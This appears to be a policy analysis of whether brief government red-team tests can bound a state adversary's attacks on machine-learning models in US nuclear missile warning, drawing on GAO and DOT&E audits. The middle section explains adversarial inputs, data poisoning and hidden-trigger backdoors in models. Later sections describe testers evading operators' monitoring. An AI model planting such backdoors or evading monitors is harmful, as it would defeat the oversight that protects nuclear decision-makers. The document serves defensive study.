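# Limits of government red teams against state attackers on AI for nuclear warning

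## Missile warning, machine learning and what a red team is asked to show

A red team is a group that attacks a system as an adversary would, with the owner's permission, to find where it fails. Governments use red teams to test weapons and military networks, usually for days or weeks at a time. They could also use them to test machine learning in missile warning, the work of detecting a ballistic missile launch and reporting it to national leaders in time for them to respond.

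Suppose a government gives a red team three weeks with a warning model, a machine-learning component that helps detect, classify or assess a possible launch. A rival state has ten years to prepare an attack on the same model. If both employ the same number of people, the rival has about 170 times as much labour available. It also works in secret, can wait for better techniques, and needs only one attack that succeeds. The red team, for its part, can inspect the model, read the documentation and question the engineers, while the rival has to steal that knowledge or guess at it. The question is whether anything the team finds, or fails to find, in three weeks can set a limit on what the rival could find in ten years.

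The three-week figure is hypothetical, but current policy allows little more time for some military AI. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. These rules cover military AI in general, and a nuclear warning component may well get a longer examination.

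### The warning chain

Missile warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that carry warning to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite estimates that American NC3 consists of more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Only some of them are used for warning.

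The first sign of a missile launch is usually the heat of the rocket motor, which infrared sensors in orbit can detect against the Earth. Reuters' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024) counted six satellites of the main American type in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator, along with a network of smaller ones. Albon's *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the Space Force had retired the last two satellites of the older Defense Support Program and was preparing to field a new architecture. A warning model is most reliable on data that resemble its training data, so a good test result on images from the old satellites may not hold for images from the new ones.

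Ground radars detect a missile later, once it has risen above their horizon. They send out radio waves and time the echo, which gives the position and speed of the object itself. According to Saltini and colleagues, the AN/TPY-2, a transportable missile-defence radar, already uses algorithms to tell a warhead from other objects. Surveillance aircraft can fill gaps in the coverage. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* also mentions sensors in space that detect nuclear explosions, but these provide evidence only after a weapon has gone off.

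Satellites and radars send data to command centres, where signal-processing equipment checks for signs of a launch, such as a strong heat source or an object on a ballistic path. When a reading exceeds a preset threshold, software generates an alert. Other software calculates where each missile is heading and when it will arrive. A warning model would fit most naturally between the raw data and the first person who sees a result.

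Analysts then compare the software's output with other intelligence and judge whether the alert is genuine. The alert travels over secure channels to hubs such as the National Military Command Center. Senior officials there can check it against further sources before they report to the president, who alone may order the use of nuclear weapons. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target, so each of these people has minutes at most.

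### Why two kinds of sensor have to agree

American practice calls for confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, a rule called dual phenomenology, because different things can fool each kind. Sunlight on high cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. The rising Moon or a piece of debris can return a radar echo but has no burning motor for an infrared sensor to detect. If each kind of sensor falsely reported a launch on one day in a thousand, and the causes were unrelated, both would do so on the same day about once in a million days.

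Two satellites that see the same flash from different angles do not give this protection, because whatever deceives one infrared sensor may deceive the other. The Nautilus Institute analysed an instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, and found that the command relies on such stereo coverage when it measures how well the warning system performs. The command uses dual phenomenology to set the threat level of a possible missile event that satellites have detected.

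Published accounts disagree about where in the chain the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the system triggers an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation, describes the rule as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. In the Nautilus Institute's account, a satellite detection alone is enough to start an assessment. An attacker who deceives one sensor would achieve nothing if the rule governs alerts, but if it governs only the later steps, the false detection still reaches people and takes up some of their half-hour.

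The calculation of one day in a million also assumes that the two sensors' errors are accidental and independent. An attacker who can arrange a false heat source and a false echo at the same moment removes that independence. So does an engineer who feeds both streams into a single model, since one flaw in the model could corrupt the reading of both. Requiring two sensors to agree before anything happens also protects against a false alarm better than against a missed launch, because a rival who wants to hide a real attack or delay its detection needs to defeat only one of them.

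### Machine learning in the chain by late 2026

As of late 2026, no public source appears to confirm that a machine-learning model is in use for missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), published that November by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes the existing American systems as semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the results. These systems still use plenty of software, including the thresholds and trajectory calculations described above, but software that applies fixed rules differs from a model that has learned its rules from data.

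Because much of the subject is classified, the lack of public confirmation that NC3 uses advanced AI is only weak evidence that it does not. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration is already under way, but they explain that they have "connected the dots" from open sources, and some of their inferences are weakly supported. For example, they expect a naval data link from the contractor BAE Systems to incorporate AI, though they acknowledge that BAE's description does not mention it. They also point to agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with American nuclear weapons laboratories, but those agreements concern research and the evaluation of language models, which are very different from processing satellite data. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, gave firmer evidence of intent when he told Congress in 2025 that AI was "central" to modernising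 NC3 and that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use.

The funded project closest to a warning model is one that Agahi describes. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Development in 2024 does not establish use in 2026, but the project shows that a warning model might in practice be a filter that selects tracks for an operator's attention. Such a filter could discard a real track or accept an invented one, and a rival might value the first error more.

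The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has asked for offers of software that fuses satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. The call, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, has a deadline of 24 September 2026. New data should be available to users within five seconds of arrival, and ideally within two. The output should serve human operators and feed directly into automated command-and-control processes. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presented the call as a search for AI that could cut through the confusion of missile defence. The call covers missile threats broadly, and a solicitation is only the start of a purchase, but a product that met the description would be the kind of single model that reads several sensor types at once.

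Other uses remain proposals. Agahi suggests that a model could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or monitor the sensors for signs of malfunction. The second use would address a known problem, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

AI has already misread intelligence in another part of the military, with serious effects. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and CNN could not find out what the ship really carried. Two of CNN's four unnamed sources said that armed personnel were planning to board the ship, and the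 other two said that military aircraft were in the air. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* relays these details. The Intercept's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treated the episode as a danger to human survival.

One news organisation, relying on anonymous sources, reported that forces prepared to intercept a ship because of a false report made with AI. One of those sources thought this "almost started a war". It is unclear who caught the mistake. Biddle and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, describe a special operations analyst who produced the report with the chatbot, whereas The Jerusalem Post's wording suggests that an analyst discovered the problem. The chatbot was interpreting intelligence about cargo and had no part in missile warning, and the accounts describe an error that no adversary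 caused. The case is relevant to warning models only because it shows that officers may act on an AI system's interpretation before anyone has established that it is wrong.

### Ways to attack a model

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could enter it, feed it false data or extract data from it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) notes that even a weapon system with no internet connection may be open to attack through a USB device or a compact disc. The report also cites the view of the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that any exchange of information is a potential access point. For a warning model, that includes the satellite's view of a rival's territory, because the rival decides what happens there.

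Machine learning systems face some kinds of attack that ordinary software does not. A phone app that sorts photos of fruit into apples and pears can illustrate these attacks.

An adversarial input is data designed to make a model produce a wrong output. For example, an attacker can make an image-recognition app label a picture of an apple "pear" by adding speckle too faint to see, without changing the app itself.

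Data poisoning alters the data a model learns from. For example, someone uploads hundreds of photographs of green apples labeled "pear" to a public collection, an app's developers train on that collection, and the finished app misidentifies green apples for every user.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. For example, a dishonest developer could train the app to answer "pear" whenever a small blue square sits in the corner of the picture. The app would still sort all ordinary photographs correctly, so a tester who didn't know about the square would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or by changing the model directly.

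The timing of these attacks affects what a red team can do about them. Attackers send adversarial inputs while the model is in use, and a red team can imitate them by making such inputs itself. But an attacker can poison a model or plant a backdoor years before the red team starts work. The team then has to search the altered model for a trigger that the attacker already knows.

### Four levels of adversary

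A test result means little unless the testers say whom they were imitating. The Pentagon sorts cyber adversaries into four levels, which GAO tabulates as follows.

| Level | Characteristics in GAO's table |
|---|---|
| Nascent | Has little or no organised cyber capability and knows nothing about the target's systems beyond what is public |
| Limited | Can find and target easily reached, unencrypted networks on common operating systems with publicly available tools; does some planning |
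| Moderate | Uses customised malware to collect intelligence widely, reaches more isolated networks and sometimes causes limited effects on networks of critical defence infrastructure |
| Advanced | May run long, complex operations that combine several sources of intelligence to reach high-value networks; may build up detailed knowledge of the target in order to do more damage |

The lower levels differ from one another in the quality of their tools. The advanced level, which includes the most capable states, differs from them in its preparation, which involves long operations and close study of one target. GAO observes that attackers have more options the more they know about a system, and that an attacker with full access may still wait for an opportune time to use it. A red team can hire people as skilled as a rival's and buy or write the same tools, but fitting years of study into a three-week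 test is much harder. The system's owner can partly make up for this by giving the team the design documents. DIU's call does something similar by requiring vendors to document their algorithms, models and training data for government evaluation.

GAO reviewed weapon tests from 2012 to 2017 and judged that the Pentagon probably knew about only a fraction of the flaws, in part because the tests did not reflect the full range of threats.

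### What it would mean to bound the attack surface

Bounding the attack surface means showing a limit to what an attacker could do. This can mean listing every flaw, estimating how many remain, or demonstrating that an attack would take more resources than a rival has. Each requires different evidence.

A complete list of flaws would be the most useful, because the owner could then repair every one. Producing it requires an exact definition of a flaw and an exhaustive search, but no team can try every input to a model that reads images. A small infrared image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take 256^4096 forms, a number with nearly 10,000 digits. A team that tried a million images a second for three weeks would test fewer than two trillion. For some models, researchers can replace the search with a mathematical proof that the answer for a given image will stay the same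 as long as every pixel changes by less than a certain amount. Such a proof covers only the images and changes it specifies, and a rival could use others.

Lists of known flaws are much easier to produce, and buyers ask for them. DIU's call requires software with no critical or high-severity entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A product could meet that requirement and still contain any number of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them.

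A less demanding task is to estimate how many flaws remain. One method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of fish by catching, marking and releasing some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one red team finds *a* flaws and a second finds *b*, with *m* flaws in both sets, and let *N* be the unknown total. If the teams search independently and all flaws are equally easy to find, the second team should find the same share of the first team's flaws as of all flaws. So *m*/*a* is about equal to *b*/*N*, and *N* is about *ab*/*m*. With 30 flaws in the first set, 20 in the second and 12 in common, the estimated total is 50. The teams have found 38 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain.

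Real flaws, however, are not equally easy to find. Both teams tend to find the obvious ones, which makes *m* too large and the estimate of *N* too small. The estimate is therefore least reliable for obscure flaws, which a patient rival has the most time to look for. If the two teams have no findings in common, the formula gives no finite answer. Even a correct estimate of 12 remaining flaws gives little assurance, because an attacker needs only one.

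Testers can also estimate a failure rate instead of a number of flaws. If a model answers correctly on all *n* cases drawn at random, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate *p* on such cases is below about 3/*n*, which comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Three thousand correct answers without an error would put the rate below about one in a thousand. This is good evidence about ordinary launches and false alarms if the test cases resemble them. It is not good evidence about attacks, because an attacker looks for a rare case that the model gets wrong and presents that one.

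The owner can set a limit on cost without knowing how many flaws exist, but has to show that the cost of the cheapest successful attack, *C*, exceeds the rival's budget, *B*. Red teams can provide stronger evidence that *C* is low than that it is high. If a team succeeds after spending a million dollars, *C* is at most a million dollars, which refutes the owner's claim if the rival can spend that much. If the team spends a million dollars and fails, *C* could still be lower, since a different approach might have worked for half the money. The failure supports the owner's claim only to the extent that the team tried the approaches a rival would try.

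To argue that *C* exceeds *B*, the owner would need either a proof that every possible attack takes a certain amount of work, or a long record of capable, well-motivated people trying the attack and failing. *C* may include the cost of stealing the model, building a copy to practise on and avoiding detection, so good secrecy and monitoring can raise it even when the model itself has flaws. The owner would also need an estimate of *B*, which is large for a nuclear-armed state and is more a matter for intelligence agencies than for testers. *C* must exceed *B* for as long as the model stays in service. A rival with ten years can wait for new tools that make the attack cheaper, so the owner also needs a forecast of how fast the cost will fall from what the red team measured in its three weeks.

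## The weapon-system tests reviewed by the Government Accountability Office, 2012 to 2017

The Pentagon classifies the flaws its testers find in particular weapons. In October 2018, after an audit of about 15 months, GAO published an account of such tests that did not name the weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the work, which became GAO's first report on cybersecurity in weapon purchasing. The Pentagon then planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on its current portfolio of major weapons.

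The auditors read reports of cybersecurity tests that the military had run between 2012 and 2017 on selected weapons, most of them still in development. They chose at least one programme from each service and several types of system, such as aircraft, ships and communications. They also interviewed officials from all the military test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine programme offices, which manage weapon purchases. They picked the nine offices to cover every service and to include weapons with many links to other systems. A sample chosen this way cannot show how common a given flaw is across the arsenal.

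GAO withheld the names of the weapons, programme offices and test reports, along with the details of the flaws. It drew fictitious weapons for its diagrams, made some examples deliberately vague and promised Congress a classified briefing. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any of the tests involved missile warning. GAO also did not publish the number of tests it reviewed. The broadcaster WRAL reported that the tested weapons were among 86 in development, but that is the size of the whole group, not the number tested.

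### What the test teams achieved

According to GAO, nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing from 2012 to 2017 had mission-critical flaws, which could keep a weapon from doing its job. In operational testing, which comes late in development, the people who will use a system try it out under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's test office had reached a similar conclusion in its annual report for 2017.

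A two-person team gained initial access to a weapon system in an hour and full control in a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see what the operators saw, disrupt the system and watch them react. A third made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. One team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data.

Most of the testers' attacks took little skill. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, so the testers looked it up on the internet. In some cases a simple scan, which probes a system to see what responds, caused parts of the weapon to shut down, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons. Another system limited each user to the functions needed for their job but did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary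 user could read an administrator's name and password in them and log in as the administrator.

Some programmes did better. One system satisfactorily kept out remote users, who have neither authorisation nor physical access. It did not keep out insiders, who have both, or "near-siders", who can get close without authorisation, like a visitor touring a ship. The result is useful to the owner, but it limits only remote attacks, and a state can recruit an insider.

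The two-person team's result sets a low upper bound on *C*, the cost of the cheapest successful attack. An attacker who started with the same access and information could take full control of one weapon with a few days of skilled labour, plus preparation. None of the tests in the report provides comparable evidence for a lower bound.

### Whether anyone noticed

In some tests the operators never detected the test team, even though one such team worked for several weeks. Another team went unnoticed despite being deliberately "noisy". Software on some weapons correctly identified the intrusion, but the users did not know about the alert. On one system the intrusion indicator was always red, so operators ignored it. When a team rebooted another system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

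Several systems recorded the testers' activity in logs that operators did not read. When operators did not notice an attack, the testers told them about it to assess their response. Operators who knew about an attack did not always respond effectively. One group spotted the intrusion and tried to block it, but the testers easily got around the block. Another group needed outside help to restore its system.

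The tests GAO reviewed give little reason to rely on monitoring to raise *C*. An owner who wants to rely on it would have to test the people who read the alerts as well as the software that produces them.

### What the tests left out

Pentagon officials told GAO that most cybersecurity tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, but they thought a determined adversary could spend months or years on a target. External factors cut one test short, leaving the team only 41 hours on the system.

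Because they had so little time, the teams looked for the easiest or most effective way in and did not try to list every flaw. A team that gets in with a default password does not need to find out whether a harder route would also work. If the owner then changes the password, the test provides little information about how long the next attacker would need.

The teams mostly used the tools and techniques of nascent to moderate adversaries, the lowest three of the Pentagon's four levels. They generally did not target industrial control systems (the computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines) or devices with no internet connection. None of the tests covered counterfeit parts. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the team was not allowed to attack. Security concerns kept another team from attacking through classified networks. Several tests restricted or simulated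 the weapon's links to outside systems.

These exclusions had practical reasons, but a state attacker would not have to respect them. They would also matter a great deal for a warning model, because a contractor may train the model on its own network, the hardware comes through a long supply chain, and the data arrive over links from satellites and radars. Testers who left out all three could examine the finished model thoroughly and still miss the places where a rival might most easily interfere.

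One Pentagon test official doubted that the time needed to break a password or enter a system was a useful measure of security. The official said that the difference between a few hours and a few days would not be meaningful to an adversary with months or years to spend. GAO therefore used the password broken in nine seconds to illustrate how easy access had been, not to measure overall security.

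A rival with ten years would have time to break into a warning system even if the job took a red team all of its three weeks, a result that would sound much better than one hour.

### How many flaws the testers missed

GAO judged that the known flaws were probably only a small part of the total. It could not calculate a percentage because nobody had counted all the flaws in the weapons, so it reasoned from the limits of the tests. Some programmes had never been tested, and where tests did take place, they were short, the teams did not look for everything, and whole categories of attack were left out.

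These facts show that the list of known flaws was incomplete, but not how many flaws were missing, since a team that finds 20 flaws in a week might have missed five others or 5,000.

Some evidence supports the conclusion that the Pentagon knew of only a small fraction of the flaws in its weapons. The test office had observed that longer tests generally find more flaws, which would be unlikely if shorter tests were already finding nearly all of them. Testers also had no chance of finding flaws in categories they ignored, such as counterfeit parts. But the conclusion covers all the Pentagon's weapons, including those that nobody had tested. Some programmes had not reached that stage, some weapons had entered service before such tests became a priority, and in other cases officials feared that a test would disrupt operations. These untested weapons account for part of the gap in the Pentagon's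 knowledge, so the same fraction cannot be assumed for a single system that has been thoroughly examined.

Two tests of the same weapon could in principle support the fish-counting estimate, which is based on the overlap between two independent searches. GAO mentions teams that exploited flaws from earlier assessments, but it does not report how many new flaws those teams found or whether they had seen the earlier lists. A team that works from a list is not searching independently. The published material therefore supports the belief that testers missed some flaws, but it sets no upper limit on how many.

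### The objection that the tests were unrealistic

Some programme officials thought the tests were unfair. Officials from one programme said the testers had received more information and access than an adversary would have. Officials from another said the testers had asked for details of the system's design, and that a test was unrealistic if it relied on the programme office to point out problem areas.

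Test organisations and the NSA dismissed these objections. They told GAO that adversaries do not face the same limits on time and money as testers, and that the extra information helps testers simulate a moderate or advanced threat more closely.

This is a reasonable answer, since a state could spend years stealing what a tester learns in a briefing. But it treats information as a substitute for time, and nobody can say how many months of espionage a set of design documents would replace. The testers had some of an advanced adversary's knowledge, at most a moderate adversary's tools, and far less time than either might have. Their privileged access made the tests harsher than an outsider's attack, but the short schedule made them milder than a state's, and there is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

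The objection also matters more for some results than for others. A default password is just as weak against an outsider who reaches the login screen, but a flaw that testers found only by reading the design might take an outsider years to discover. If testers with the full design of a warning model cannot deceive it, that is better evidence of security than the failure of a team that knew nothing about the model.

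Many programme officials believed their systems were secure, including some whose programmes had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Officials from one Pentagon agency listed the security controls (safeguards such as firewalls and encryption) they had installed, but could not point to test results. A control can be present and still be easy to defeat, as the system with unencrypted internal messages showed. *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity* (Chitikila, 2019), a set of slides by an assistant director on the audit, listed "discounting results" and "pointing to controls" among the challenges the Pentagon had to overcome.

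### Repairs before and after a weapon enters service

The results describe the weapons when they were tested, and programmes could repair the flaws before the weapons entered service. GAO also expected the results from 2012 to 2017 to reflect mostly older policies, because the Pentagon had paid little attention to weapon cybersecurity until about 2014. A newer system whose engineers considered security from the start might have fewer easy flaws. The findings are therefore weak evidence about the security of American weapons in 2018, and even weaker evidence about a warning model built in 2026.

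Programmes did not always repair the flaws that assessments found. One test report showed that a programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws from a previous assessment, and the new team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution but had not implemented it because of contractor error. In another test, a team exploited 10 flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

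Even a diligent programme can be slow to patch its software. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months because a change to one component can affect others. Some weapons in service have to return to particular locations to be patched.

Secrecy slows repairs further. The Pentagon typically classifies flaws in weapons in service as Top Secret or higher, and officials who assessed individual weapons' flaws were not allowed to share the details with other programmes. Some experts told the auditors that designers who had not heard about known flaws were still building them into new systems. The Pentagon has a reason for the secrecy, since a rival who stole a list of unrepaired flaws could skip much of the work of finding them. A warning model would probably be subject to similar rules,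 so its designers might not learn from the failures of other military models.

### Later reports, 2021 to 2026

In March 2021 GAO reported that the Pentagon was doing more cybersecurity testing. All five programmes it examined (a radar, an anti-jamming system, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile) had carried out or planned such tests during development. One had completed four assessments within a year and changed its design as a result. Two of the assessments were adversarial, meaning that independent testers attacked the system. The other two were cooperative examinations, which aim to identify all significant flaws.

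The auditors welcomed the extra tests but warned that testing alone did "not guarantee better outcomes", because programmes had previously left known flaws unrepaired. Of the 42 major programmes GAO reviewed in 2020, 14 had not completed any cybersecurity assessment. The 2021 report repeated the judgement that the Pentagon probably knew about only a fraction of its flaws, but added no new measurement. It focused on contracts and did not examine testing in depth, and the auditors had avoided classified sources because of the pandemic.

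Three of the five programmes had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. One contract had requirements for dust, sand, fungus and vibration in transport, with separate vibration figures for jet and propeller aircraft, but no detailed requirements for cybersecurity. Contractors told GAO that requests for proposals often contained only a general instruction such as "be cyber resilient". None of the five contracts, when first awarded, specified how the government would verify that a system met its cybersecurity requirements.

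The contracts had no pass mark for resistance to attack comparable to a requirement that a vehicle reach 60 miles an hour. This is a problem for testers as well as contractors, because testers have no clear basis for saying that a system has failed. The one contract with detailed requirements mostly listed controls that the system had to have. Officials at one programme had tried to specify performance instead but could not agree on terms with the contractor. The Pentagon was also helping to develop a tailored list of controls for NC3 systems. GAO noted that such lists may help a programme choose its controls but do not ensure that it implements them well.

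GAO recommended that the services issue guidance on how to write cybersecurity requirements, and ways to verify them, into contracts. The Army did so in March 2022. In May 2026 the Navy still had no such guidance for itself or the Marine Corps and expected to finish it by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes and describes a six-phase testing process. A programme first studies its cybersecurity requirements. It then "characterises" its attack surface, which means identifying flaws an adversary might use and planning how to evaluate their effects, but does not establish a limit on what an adversary could do. Testers then carry out a cooperative search for flaws and an adversarial test during development, and repeat both during operational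 testing.

Programmes do not always follow this order. The auditors found that two projects to modernise the B-52 bomber, which has a nuclear role, each planned to hold two important cybersecurity tests after production had begun. The Pentagon's guidance recommended holding them during development, because later tests leave less time and money for repairs. One project is replacing the bomber's engines and the other its radar. Neither is a warning system, but they show that a nuclear role does not guarantee early testing. Some problems may not be recorded. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that staff cuts had allowed weapons to reach their users with "undocumented shortfalls", including in their ability to survive attack.

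## Pentagon red teams measured against the most capable states, 2019 to 2026

Most of the testers in GAO's 2018 audit used the tools and techniques of nascent to moderate adversaries. With more time and fewer restrictions, they might have been able to imitate an advanced one. The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) has given its own view of how well testers can imitate advanced adversaries in its annual reports to Congress, including those for the fiscal years ending on 30 September 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025.

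### Who runs the red teams

DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, does not own the red teams it uses. Its fiscal 2019 report listed eight red teams with NSA certification. The Air Force and the Army had two each. The Navy, the Marine Corps, the NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides networks for the Pentagon, had one each.

The office plans assessments, pays for red teams to take part and reports the results. Much of this work goes through its Cyber Assessment Program, which Congress set up in fiscal 2003 to find out how well military commands can operate under cyber attack. For difficult jobs, the office can bring in specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies. But it depends on the services to staff and support most of the teams, so it lacks the power to rebuild a team it finds inadequate.

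### The office's judgements, year by year

DOT&E reported that in fiscal 2019 several teams imitated an adversary's malware and methods well, but most worked at the moderate level or below, and none could routinely work at the advanced level. Several teams had lost so much skill that the office could no longer use them effectively, and they were at risk of losing their certification. The office began providing experts to these teams, but warned that they would recover only if the services gave them much more support.

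Tests of individual weapons had the same weakness. The office followed more than 60 cyber tests of 36 programmes that year, and in most of them the simulated threat was much more limited than an advanced adversary. It warned that unrepresentative tests could give network owners "a false sense of confidence".

Three years later the office still saw a "large gap" between what advanced adversaries could do and what red teams could imitate. *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a chapter of DOT&E's fiscal 2022 report, attributes the gap to too little time on the network, limited tools, deficient tactics, unrealistic rules of engagement and a lack of planning for a whole campaign. Private companies were also hiring away the best operators with high salaries and remote work.

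By the following year the teams had lost many of their experienced and master-level operators. In its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023, DOT&E estimated that replacing them would take many years and significantly more resources.

For fiscal 2025, DOT&E gave no comparable rating of the teams' level. It observed that they were finding it harder to gain and keep access to networks, and that they needed more resources to improve their capabilities and support more assessments. The difficulty may be due to better defences, the loss of skilled people from the teams, or both, and the published results do not show which. To find out, the office would need to measure the teams themselves, for example by having them attack the same practice network every year.

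The office had an interest in describing the teams as weak, since it was asking for more money for them in the same reports. But it had sponsored or overseen the tests it was criticising, so admitting their limits could make it look less effective. Its staff also had access to classified results and intelligence that outsiders lack. Its judgement that no team routinely reached the advanced level in 2019 is therefore fairly strong evidence, but it is seven years old, and there is no equally direct public statement about the teams in 2026.

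Congress addressed the red teams' capabilities in section 1507 of the defence act for fiscal 2024. DOT&E says that, in response, it "monitors and reports on" those capabilities and has continued to work with the teams through a group that develops tools and techniques. The office's list of fiscal 2025 reports does not include a separate review of red teams. It may have completed one in another year or kept it classified, but no published result shows whether the gap between the red teams and the most capable states has narrowed.

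### What the teams could not imitate

Some of the gap comes from tools. In fiscal 2023 the office supported work on a way to change the signatures of red-team software, the patterns that virus scanners look for. This suggests that scanners had been catching some teams because their tools were familiar. A state that writes new malware for an important target would avoid this problem, so a defender who stops a red team's software may still miss the state's.

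Red teams have also had less practice with attacks outside ordinary computer networks. In fiscal 2019 testers were still developing tools to assess the specialised data links that connect aircraft and vehicles. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2022 that relatively simple attacks carried by radio signals could cause major disruptions to military missions, and observed more such disruptions the next year. Missile warning depends on radio links, which a team that could attack only office computers would miss.

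An advanced adversary can also combine several kinds of access in one campaign. It might steal design documents from a contractor, use them to choose a building, send someone inside and then attack the network from there. The office has found evidence that each step can work. It analysed past breaches of defence contractors and found that these had exposed extensive information about several major programmes. In fiscal 2025 it sponsored nine missions in which teams tried to get physical access to military facilities, and the teams found weaknesses at several sites that made a later cyber attack possible. A team that tests only one step may find it secure even though an attacker could get around it.

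American secrecy also makes advanced adversaries harder to imitate. Intelligence agencies classify much of what they know about these adversaries so highly that assessment teams cannot fully use it. DOT&E warned in fiscal 2023 that military personnel might therefore be unprepared even for threats the government already knew about.

The red teams' most serious gap in testing a warning model may be in methods for attacking machine learning. In fiscal 2022 the office set up a working group to identify methods and tools for this. The next year it ran the first of a series of tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario, and arranged to receive models under development for red teams to practise on. In fiscal 2025 it was still developing ways to evaluate such systems, and only one of the 72 events it listed for that year was an assessment of AI and machine learning. The Pentagon's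 four levels describe cyber adversaries, so a team that performs at the moderate level against a network may have little experience with adversarial inputs or backdoors.

### Rules of engagement and restricted networks

A red team on a working military network has to avoid disrupting real operations. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E wrote that most exercises and tests did not allow the teams to cause major effects, a problem it had been reporting for more than a decade. Three years later, exercise leaders still seldom permitted realistic effects and prioritized training goals. The office concluded that it had only limited data on whether forces could carry out their missions during an advanced attack.

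Some commands have become more willing to accept disruption. Indo-Pacific Command led a move from training exercises to more realistic rehearsals in fiscal 2023. But in fiscal 2025, DOT&E found that commands continued to allow "controlled, low-impact effects" and were still cautious about effects that might interfere with training. DOT&E was working to expand the list of effects that red teams may use.

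The owner of a warning system would have good reason to be even more cautious, since a false missile track in the live system could cause the crisis the test is meant to prevent. Testers could insert the track into a copy of the system instead, but the result would then depend on how closely the copy matched the original, and it would provide little evidence about how the people on duty would react.

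Commercial clouds have been a clearer case of restricted access. In fiscal 2022 the Pentagon was moving important missions and classified data onto computers owned by cloud companies, but its contracts did not let it independently test the companies' infrastructure. By fiscal 2023 new contracts and legislation required such assessments, but limited access had so far kept the Pentagon from doing them. If a contractor trained a warning model in a commercial cloud, a red team without access to the underlying systems could not rule out an attacker there.

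The fiscal 2025 chapter does not name any military network that was closed to testers. DOT&E wrote that it had worked with the owners of sensitive networks to get red teams timely approval. Owners evidently still had to approve the work, and a delay could leave a team less time to test. The office also used separate practice networks, called ranges, for threats that might be unsuitable for networks in daily use.

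### Persistent cyber operations

The office has tried to close the gap in time between red teams and state attackers through persistent cyber operations, in which a red team stays on a network much longer than the one or two weeks of an ordinary test or exercise. The length of its stay, called dwell time, is then closer to that of a state.

In an operation of this kind, planners first choose targets, and they may use real intelligence about adversaries to do so. The red team then studies the network slowly enough to avoid attention. Once it has a foothold, it gives itself greater privileges and moves from one system to another until it can cause an effect at a time of its choosing. When an exercise begins, the team can pass its access to a second red team that plays the enemy, giving that team a position it would not have had time to build during the exercise.

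The best-documented example, in fiscal 2023, lasted about six months. Three red teams worked across several regions and many networks to prepare for two linked exercises, one at Indo-Pacific Command and one at Transportation Command, which moves American forces and supplies. In fiscal 2025, teams used access gained at one command to attack activity in another command's area. A rival could do the same, so a well-defended headquarters may still be exposed through a weaker partner.

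The office's lists show where it sponsored persistent operations in each year.

| Fiscal year | Commands and other organisations covered |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Strategic Commands; Air Force |
| 2022 | Central, European, Indo-Pacific and Strategic Commands; Air Force; Missile Defense Agency |
| 2023 | Seven commands, including Indo-Pacific and Transportation |
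| 2025 | Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Special Operations and Transportation Commands; Air Force |

The text of the 2019 report gives the number of commands as six, but its table lists five commands and the Air Force. In fiscal 2023 the office planned to make every combatant command eligible for a persistent operation each year. The 2025 list includes five of the 11 U.S. combatant commands. Strategic Command is on the lists for 2019 and 2022 but not 2025, although it took part in other kinds of assessment that year.

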